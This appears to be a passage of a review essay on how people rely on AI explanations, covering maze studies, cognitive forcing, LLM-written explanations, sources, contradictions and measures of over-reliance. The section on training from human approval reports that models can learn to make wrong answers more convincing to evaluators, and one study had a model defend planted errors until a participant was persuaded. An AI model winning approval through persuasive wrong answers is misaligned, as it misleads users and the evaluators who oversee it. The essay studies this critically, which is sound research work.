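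There is less evidence from medicine, but it points in a similar direction. Casolin and colleagues report that Cabitza and colleagues applied their odds ratios to four of their own earlier studies of medical diagnosis. Wrong advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, while the results for right advice were mixed. In a clinical experiment by Du and colleagues, people accepted recommendations about equally often whether they saw highlighted factors or similar cases, but the overall acceptance rate does not separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

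### Explanations as a way to check the answer

In most of these experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. To check an AI's argument about an LSAT question, a person has to read both the question and the argument. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why explanations so often fail to reduce over-reliance. They think people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit of a right answer, though not always consciously.

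An invented example with mazes illustrates this. A right answer is worth ten points, and the AI is right 80% of the time. A person can always solve a maze without the AI, but the effort is equivalent to losing one point on an easy maze and six on a hard one. The AI may also highlight its path to the exit, and checking that path takes effort equivalent to losing half a point. If the path is wrong, the person then solves the maze themselves.

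| Strategy | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer without checking | 8 | 8 |
| Solve the maze alone | 9 | 4 |
| Check the highlighted path | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Without a highlighted path, people do best by solving the easy maze themselves and accepting the AI's answer on the hard one. Highlighting the path makes checking the AI's answer the best strategy on both mazes. The explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only on the hard maze, because people had no reason to over-rely on the easy one. If the AI instead gave its path as written directions that took four points' worth of effort to follow, checking the hard maze would yield only 4.8 points, and people should go back to accepting the answer. If a right answer were worth 30 points, they should check even the written directions, because checking would yield 24.8 points and accepting 24.

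Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four exits, but only one led out. In the first study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Half saw only the exit the AI suggested, and half also saw the AI's path to it. The AI was wrong on one maze in five. Without a path, people accepted its wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes than on small ones. Seeing the path reduced over-reliance on the large mazes, where it also appeared to improve accuracy, but made no clear difference on the small or medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction on the medium mazes as well.

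In the later studies, the explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to follow, for example when they highlighted a path instead of listing directions such as "left, up, right, up". People also over-relied less when a correct answer paid more. In the last study, an explanation was worth more money to participants when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

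These results are good evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers made its path go through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake. Errors in real models are rarely so easy to see. The studies also mainly measured over-reliance, so they provide less evidence about whether people became more likely to reject correct suggestions.

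Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps a person with an AI do better than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. The AI finds a solution, and the person checks it and has to solve the problem only if the check fails.

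The same type of explanation may let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify the answer. A highlighted sentence of praise in a film review does not show that the review is positive, because the writer may change their mind in the last paragraph. An explanation can be useful without describing how the AI really reached its answer. People often find an answer by intuition and construct the justification afterwards, and Fok and Weld point out that such a justification can still be worth checking. A complete list of the numerical weights in a large model would be perfectly accurate but of no practical use.

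An explanation could also help by exposing a flaw in the AI's reasoning, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept that this happens, but give two reasons why it seldom improves performance. First, an AI can reach a wrong answer through plausible reasoning, so the person notices no problem, or a correct answer through bad reasoning, so the person may reject it. Second, even someone who correctly distrusts the explanation still has to solve the problem from scratch. Some answers are also impossible to verify at the time. For example, no explanation can show whether a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on future events.

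To support their claim, Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from earlier studies.

| | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| No verification, no complementary performance | 21 |
| No verification, complementary performance with or without the explanation | 3 |
| Verification and complementary performance | 5 |

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations permitted verification, and they give no sign that they did so without knowing the results. One of their five successes is a study of people answering quiz questions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which both worked on, apparently lists the same study among those without complementary performance, because the AI was better than top trivia players. Tasks with checkable explanations also tend to have definite answers, so the classification cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that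 of the task. The maze studies test the idea better, because the researchers changed how much effort checking took while the task was still solving mazes.

There are also counterexamples, at least if the goal is appropriate reliance rather than complementary performance. Wang and Yin compared several types of explanation for predictions about reoffending and forest cover, two tasks that Fok and Weld count as failures. Yet according to Casolin and colleagues, showing the importance of different factors helped participants accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones. People could not have verified a prediction of reoffending, but they may have noticed when the AI gave weight to the wrong factors. The highlighting in the book reviews likewise helped people reject wrong answers without proving which answer was right.

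An explanation can help people even if it doesn't let them verify the AI's answer, provided they know enough about the subject to recognise a bad reason and the AI tends to give bad reasons when it is wrong. Easy verification is also not enough to make an explanation useful. For example, a path drawn through a small maze is easy to check, but it saves hardly any work because the maze is easy to solve. Explanations are most likely to help when checking them is much easier than doing the task and when the check reveals mistakes.

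### Attention and self-knowledge

A checkable explanation helps only people who read it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos used three methods, known as cognitive forcing, to try to make people think harder during a nutrition task. *Knowing About Knowing* lists the methods: showing the AI's advice only on request, asking for a decision before showing the advice, and making people wait for it.

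People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people also followed right advice less often, so part of the change may be that they were less willing to accept any advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so ratings were again a poor guide to performance.

Weighing effort against benefit can also explain this result. If people have already thought about a question, they save less effort by accepting the AI's answer unchecked. But cognitive forcing makes them spend that effort on every case, even when the advice is right, which may be why they dislike it. Fok and Weld suggest combining it with explanations that are easier to check. More recent designs require a different kind of effort. Raees and Papangelis describe work from 2025 in which people see only part of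 an explanation, to encourage them to reflect on their decisions.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju) examined how people judge their own competence. Someone who disagrees with an AI has to decide which of them is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a person is right 50% of the time but believes they are right 80% of the time, and correctly believes that the AI is right 70% of the time. Without any other clue, they will keep their own answer in every disagreement. Explaining the AI's reasoning does not correct their overestimate of their own accuracy.

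In the experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions about short passages, with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less and tended to reject advice they should have followed. This is consistent with the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the tendency of less competent people to overrate their skill. But overconfidence is hard to separate from lack of skill here, because a group of people who scored lower than they thought will contain many who are bad at the task.

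The study tested two remedies. Explanations that identified the logical units behind the AI's answer made no clear difference to people's self-assessments or their reliance. A tutorial made people's self-assessments much more accurate. It showed them the right answers to questions they had got wrong and explained why those answers were right and their own were wrong.

However, more accurate self-knowledge did not consistently improve reliance. People who had overestimated themselves relied somewhat more appropriately on the AI after the tutorial, but He and colleagues describe the improvement as limited and not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves became significantly worse in both reliance and performance. The researchers suspect that these participants began to feel superior to the AI when they learned that they were better than they had thought. Underestimating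 themselves had helped them because it made them listen to advice.

### Good explanations for bad advice

Explanations can also be wrong, independently of the advice they accompany. An AI may identify a bird correctly but support its answer with pictures of another species, or it may name the wrong species and show accurate pictures of that species.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues studied such combinations with bird photographs in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024; "XAI" is short for explainable AI). They varied whether the explanation was correct, whether it used a written description of the bird's features or example pictures, and how assertive the AI sounded. They also compared people with different levels of expertise. According to Casolin and colleagues, example pictures that did not match the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. Participants may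 have taken a mismatch as a sign that the AI was unreliable, without using the pictures to check its answer.

Experts were more likely than novices to follow wrong suggestions when the example pictures were correct, possibly because they recognised that the pictures showed the species named and took this as support for the suggestion. Knowledge of a subject therefore does not always protect people from persuasive explanations. The AI in this experiment was much more accurate than many of the participants, so following it was often a good strategy.

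RAIR and RSR do not capture these effects, because they depend only on whether the advice and the person's decisions were right. Morrison and colleagues therefore extended them to account for incorrect explanations, and Raees and Papangelis list an additional measure from Morrison and colleagues' work, *deception of reliance*. The invented example below shows why such an extension is needed by dividing each ratio according to whether the explanation matches the advice.

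| | Explanation matches the advice | Explanation does not match |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.80 |

People here accept advice more readily when the explanation matches it, whether the advice is right or wrong. If 80% of the explanations match, the overall RAIR and RSR are both 0.64. If the developers then fix the mismatches, RAIR rises to 0.70 and RSR falls to 0.60, although people respond to each kind of explanation as before. Reporting only the overall ratios would suggest that users had become more trusting, when in fact more of the explanations matched the AI's advice.

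With separate ratios, researchers can tell these two changes apart, but they need many more cases. A participant with four eligible cases for RAIR might have only one in which the explanation does not match. Researchers who want to study incorrect explanations therefore have to include enough cases that contain them, just as they often add wrong advice to study over-reliance.

### Why the results are hard to add up

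Raees and Papangelis tried to summarise how the methods in the experiments they reviewed affected appropriate reliance, and counted seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect.

This count covers more than explanations, however. The positive results include cognitive forcing and second opinions from other people, and the negative ones include harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI. Highlighting and similar examples mostly appear under "no effect", but one form of explanation that sets out a logical deduction is listed as positive. The count also gives small and large experiments the same weight.

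Two of the positive results come from *To Trust or to Think* and the maze studies, which the review lists as measuring over-reliance but not under-reliance. In a two-step experiment, someone who ignored the AI completely would do very well on a measure of over-reliance.

Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways. Vasconcelos and colleagues divide the wrong suggestions people accept by all the wrong suggestions they see. One minus RSR uses only cases where the person was right at first. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the number of right answers people abandon by all their initial disagreements with the AI, including those where the AI was right. The three definitions give very different figures for the earlier example with 100 cases.

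| Definition of over-reliance | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong advice accepted | 65% | 80% | 60% |
| One minus RSR | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Right answers abandoned, as a share of all disagreements | 10% | 20% | 7% |

If two papers define over-reliance differently, a rate of 20% may describe the persuasive explanation in one and the checkable explanation in the other. The three displays rank in the same order under each definition, so comparisons within an experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments.

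The studies also used different comparison groups. Bansal and colleagues tested what an explanation adds when people already see the AI's confidence, whereas Casolin and colleagues tested what it adds to the advice alone. Participants who judged reviews learned the right answer after every decision, while those who judged birds or mazes got no feedback during the main task. The share of wrong advice ranged from 16% for the reviews to 42% for the birds. Any of these differences could change how people respond to the same explanation. So could the number of possible answers, which Casolin and colleagues suggest might be one reason highlighting seemed to lower RAIR for bird photographs but raised it in the original hotel-review experiment.

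Pooling many experiments helps with small samples but not with differences in what the experiments tested. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. However, an explanation can improve a team's decisions even if the team does worse than the AI alone.

The signal detection analysis by Berger and colleagues, which bears more directly on explanations, found no clear overall change in discernment or willingness to accept. This is more consistent with the results for beer reviews and bird photographs than with the hope that explanations generally help people recognise mistakes. But an average close to zero could hide opposite effects, such as an explanation that exposes errors in one task and one that makes them more convincing in another. To find out, researchers would have to record how much effort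 each explanation takes to check and how often the AI's mistakes are visible in it, and then test whether the benefits appear where checking is easy.

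## Explanations written by language models

Explanations that highlight words or show similar examples are calculated from a model and its data. A language model instead writes its explanation in ordinary prose, usually in the same response as the answer. This makes the explanation easier to read but removes some of the clues that an answer is wrong.

### What changes when the model writes the argument

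When LIME highlights the word "is" as a sign that a hotel review is genuine, most readers can see that the reason is poor. A language model asked to defend the same verdict will give fluent, plausible reasons, whether or not the verdict is right.

Haduong and Smith used an extreme version of this in their hotel-review experiment. One group of participants saw explanations written by ChatGPT. A separate classifier labelled each review genuine or deceptive, and ChatGPT then had to justify that label in fewer than 50 words. In one explanation, it wrote that a review was deceptive because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no downsides. All the reviews in the experiment were positive, so the same explanation would have fitted many of the genuine ones.

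ChatGPT's text could not have described the classifier's reasoning, because ChatGPT was given only the label. More often, the same model writes both the answer and the explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that even then, the explanation need not describe how the model arrived at the answer. A reader may still be able to check the explanation, but it is less likely to expose bad reasoning, because the model can write about something other than the reasoning it used.

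Experiments are also harder to design when the advice and the explanation come in one text. Language models rarely give an answer alone, so a comparison group that sees only the answer is using something unlike the real product. People often ask a question because they have no answer of their own, and researchers cannot calculate RAIR or RSR without a participant's first decision. Researchers can ask participants to guess first, but the guess may mean very little.

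### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages found by a search engine. Participants relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages, especially when mistakes are serious. The experiment had only 16 people per condition, and the models are now several generations old.

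Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These people looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign that an answer was unreliable. The researchers then ran a larger experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

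| | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation | Increased | Increased |
| Adding sources | Increased, but less than with an explanation | Decreased |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers, while sources helped them tell the two apart. This difference did not appear in participants' ratings. When a response included either an explanation or sources, participants were more confident, rated the response as better justified, and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

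Links can help only if they lead to relevant evidence and people open them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on links, and an evaluation that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in answers from search engines built on language models. The benefit of sources in their own experiment may therefore not carry over to a product with worse links or busier users.

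Contradictions within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers. The evidence was limited because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the effect might have come from those particular questions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect more systematically with 604 people. It used the same kind of task, but every answer had an explanation, and half of the explanations contradicted themselves, for right and wrong answers alike. One response, for example, stated that scuba diving is possible at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the authorities have banned it completely.

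| Theta's response | Participants who gave the same answer |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 85% |
| Contradictory | 62% |
| Right | 71% |
| Wrong | 80% |

People clearly noticed many of the contradictions. The difference between right and wrong answers was not statistically reliable and was in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that some participants already held mistaken beliefs about these questions. The study did not record participants' first decisions, so some of the agreement with wrong answers may have been coincidence.

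Contradictions help people judge answers only if they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose 25% of a model's wrong answers contradict themselves, as in the earlier experiment, but only 5% of its right answers do. If people respond as they did to Theta, they will follow about 84% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones. Even readers who respond strongly to contradictions will accept most of the wrong answers, because most of those answers don't contradict themselves.

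### A written argument compared with highlighted words

In Haduong and Smith's experiment, 101 participants saw ChatGPT's explanations, 102 saw LIME highlighting and 99 saw only the classifier's verdict. The researchers report that when participants earned a bonus for each correct decision, RAIR and RSR were both higher with ChatGPT's explanations than with the verdict alone. They also report that the ChatGPT group was significantly more accurate across the whole experiment than either of the other groups (p < 0.001).

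Half of the classifier's verdicts were wrong, and participants were right about 52% of the time before they saw any advice. The classifier was therefore right in only about half of its disagreements with participants, so accepting more of its verdicts would have corrected about as many decisions as it made wrong. To become more accurate, participants would have had to get better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, even though ChatGPT argued for every label it was given. This could happen if ChatGPT found more specific evidence when the label was true.

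However, the published figures conflict. A table in the appendix gives all three groups identical accuracy under every type of pressure, with an overall figure of 54% after advice, which cannot be right if one group did significantly better. The researchers' statistical models also associate explanations with *lower* RSR and accuracy. These models represent the three displays with a single variable, so the direction of the association depends on how the researchers numbered the displays, which they do not specify. The experiment is weak evidence that explanations written to order improve judgement until somebody repeats it.

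The results under pressure are less surprising. In one part of the experiment, participants earned 50 cents for a right answer but lost 80 cents for a wrong one. They spent 40% longer on their first decisions and 10% longer considering the advice, yet with ChatGPT's explanations, RAIR fell by 5% and RSR by 8%. Higher rewards had reduced over-reliance in the maze studies, where people could use the extra effort to trace the highlighted path. Extra effort cannot help people check a claim that a review is fake because it praises the hotel too much.

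In another part, participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. Both ratios again fell significantly with ChatGPT's explanations, although participants took only about 20 seconds on average. One participant said they had simply gone with the AI's decision in the timed cases.

### Higher scores without better error detection

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested explanations by a more recent language model, GPT-5.1. The 240 participants, who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the right answers. The model judged each listing three times, using only the photographs, only the written specifications, and then both. All participants saw the overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the listings. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, and some saw a written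 explanation with every verdict they were shown, which made four groups of 60.

The researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of final decisions that are correct. The last two columns below separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

| | Correct decisions | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
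| All three verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 points when people saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points when they saw all three, but there was no sign that explanations helped people catch mistakes. When the two comparisons are combined, participants followed 74.6% of right verdicts with explanations and 69.9% without. They overruled 37.7% of wrong verdicts with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

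The score rose mainly because explanations made people agree with the AI more often, by about 4.1 points across all cases. If people had chosen those extra cases at random, three-quarters would have been gains and one-quarter losses, for a net improvement of about two points, or roughly two-thirds of the average improvement of 2.9 points. The remaining point or so might reflect better judgement, but the researchers found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice.

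The overall effect is uncertain. It met the researchers' criterion for significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.025), but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 3.7 points or more. Participants also received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to examine the explanations carefully. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct.

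The 5.1-point gain from the simplest display to the richest depends even more on the AI's accuracy. The richest display raised the share of right verdicts that people followed by 9.6 points and lowered the share of wrong verdicts they overruled by 8.4 points. With an AI that is right half the time, the same changes would add only 0.6 points. If the AI were right less than about 47% of the time, as it might be on unusually hard cases, the richest display would lead to fewer correct decisions than the simplest.

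Showing people the separate verdicts made almost no difference when those verdicts disagreed. When they agreed, showing them raised the share of right overall verdicts that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong ones that people overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was right.

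People may have treated the two verdicts as independent evidence, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. A language model's long answer can create the same impression when it supports a conclusion with several arguments that no one has checked independently.

### When human approval trains the model

People's preferences also affect the explanations that models learn to write. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or rate a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses that would score well. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models explain their answers by default because people tend to prefer longer responses. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer responses also raised people's confidence.

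The danger is that training can raise approval without making answers more accurate. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *r* the chance that an evaluator approves a right answer, and *q* the chance that they approve a wrong one. The average approval rate is then

approval = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *q*.

A hypothetical model is right 60% of the time. Training could either make it more accurate or make its wrong answers more convincing.

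| | Accuracy (*a*) | Right answers approved (*r*) | Wrong answers approved (*q*) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| More accurate answers | 70% | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| More convincing wrong answers | 60% | 80% | 60% | 72% |

Training that rewards approval would favour the more convincing model, even though it is no more accurate. It would also halve the gap between *r* and *q*, making evaluators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the reward depends on what evaluators approve rather than on what is true.

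In a 2024 paper, Wen and colleagues found evidence that training on human feedback made models' wrong answers more convincing to evaluators. This goes further than the finding that people like fluent explanations, because it concerns what happens when models are trained to win people's approval. But the study tested the models and training methods of its time, and the size of the effect in a current model depends on how developers trained it.

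The effect should be weaker where evaluators can catch mistakes. If they never approve a wrong answer, *q* is zero and a model cannot gain approval by making wrong answers more persuasive. Developers can sometimes get close to this by checking answers automatically, for example by running tests on a program. Such a check rewards correct answers, but not necessarily explanations that help a reader recognise incorrect ones.

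### Splitting an answer into claims

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer. If someone asks for a three-day itinerary in Copenhagen, the response may contain a good choice of museums, a wrong admission price and a restaurant in another city. Classifying the whole itinerary as right or wrong would hide most of the person's decisions about which parts to rely on.

Researchers can instead split the response into claims, decide whether each is correct, and record which ones the person keeps. They can then calculate the share of correct claims kept and the share of wrong claims kept, much as they would for separate pieces of advice. In the following invented example, a model's itinerary contains 20 correct claims and 10 wrong ones.

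| | Copies everything | Writes a short itinerary | Checks and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims kept (of 20) | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong claims kept (of 10) | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Difference between the two shares | 0 points | 0 points | 60 points |

A person who writes a short itinerary that keeps 30% of both the right and the wrong claims has shown no discernment, even though they keep as few wrong claims as someone who checks and edits.

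This method still leaves researchers to decide how to weight claims, since the city a restaurant is in matters more than the colour of its door. Claims can also depend on each other. If the model gets the date of a public holiday wrong, several opening times may be wrong too, and a person who notices the wrong date can correct them all. An answer can also mislead by omitting a warning, for example, and a list of its claims will not show the omission. The person may already have known some of the facts, so keeping a correct claim does not necessarily mean they relied on the model.

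### Planting errors and recording behaviour

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so researchers sometimes plant errors and see which ones go uncorrected. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks to do with GPT-4, with 15 minutes for each attempt.

| Task | What the researchers planted | How they measured over-reliance |
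|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | How much worse people did with the model than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered facts | Share of the altered facts in the final summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 errors that people could check online | Share of the errors in the final itinerary |

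Planted errors let researchers check whether a particular mistake ends up in someone's finished work. But the measures for the summary and the trip divide by all the planted errors, including those that a person never used. Someone who writes very little, like the person with the short itinerary, will therefore score well even if they noticed no errors. These measures also ignore correct information that people rejected, so they cannot detect under-reliance. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than a model's natural mistakes, and they tell researchers nothing about the kinds of error they did not think to plant.

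Liu and colleagues also recorded what people did as they worked, including scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and switching windows. They cut these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a clustering algorithm to sort similar segments into 154 groups. They kept the 54 groups whose average over-reliance scores also held for data they had set aside, and examined the 18 where over-reliance was notably high or low.

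In the trip-planning task, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. Those who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, some people who over-relied went back to the model's answer for every item, while others read it once and finished the ranking on their own. People who relied less were also more likely to start by reading the instructions or the article carefully.

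These patterns could help a designer decide when to prompt someone to check an answer. But some of them are close to the over-reliance the researchers were measuring, since anyone who pastes an unedited paragraph also pastes its planted errors. The researchers gave each segment the over-reliance score of the person's whole task, so the analysis cannot show when someone accepted a mistake. Most of the patterns appeared in only one task, and some were based on data from very few people. The time limit may also have encouraged copying. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to build a system that predicts over-reliance.

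Records of behaviour don't capture checks that people make in their heads or on another device. An unchecked answer also doesn't always indicate over-reliance. For example, a chemist who reads that water contains hydrogen has no reason to open the source.

Another approach, Rel-A.I., is a framework for studying how people's reliance on language models changes with context, including the subject of a question and how competent the model seems. Comparing contexts can reveal influences that an experiment with one topic would miss. But to tell whether these changes in reliance are appropriate, researchers also need to know how often the model is right in each context. For example, it is sensible to follow a model more often on arithmetic than on law if it makes fewer mistakes in arithmetic.

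### Following a conversation over several turns

A conversation gives people chances to question an answer before they act on it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied these responses in two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. They paired 489,283 answers with the user's next message. In about 369,000 of these pairs, the answer contained something that could be checked and the user engaged with it. A language model then sorted the user's replies into three types:

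- *Accepting*: the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- *Checking*: the user asks for a source, a reason or confirmation.
- *Challenging*: the user disputes the answer or offers a correction.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected appeals to authority made many mistakes, and a correction based on a small sample lowers the 32% to about 21%. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved. Even so, appeals to authority were much more common than links. This matters because Kim and colleagues found that access to sources helped people reject wrong answers.

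Records of several turns can also make it seem that one doubt leads to another when some conversations just contain much more questioning than others, for example because the user needs technical help. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. Most of this association came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared turns within the same conversation, among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, it almost disappeared, although a small association remained in longer conversations.

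The main weakness of this method is that nobody knows which answers were right, so it can't distinguish users who accept correct answers from users who accept false ones. The records also leave out clicks on links and searches outside the conversation. The analysis excludes answers to which the user never replied, so it misses someone who copies a wrong answer into a report and leaves. A human reviewer agreed with about 90% of the language model's labels for replies it had classed as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

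Questioning a wrong answer does not always keep people from accepting it. Liu and colleagues instructed their model to defend its planted errors. One participant in the ranking task discussed their disagreements with the model and reported that "it convinced me". Biswas and Lin's categories would group this person with someone who wrongly disputed a correct answer and then changed their mind, because both challenged the model and then accepted its reply.

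To distinguish these cases, researchers need questions with known answers and a record of what the person believed before the conversation. They could also ask for an answer and a confidence rating after each reply, which would show when a wrong argument persuaded the person. But these interruptions might make people think harder than usual, as asking for a first decision can in the two-step protocol.
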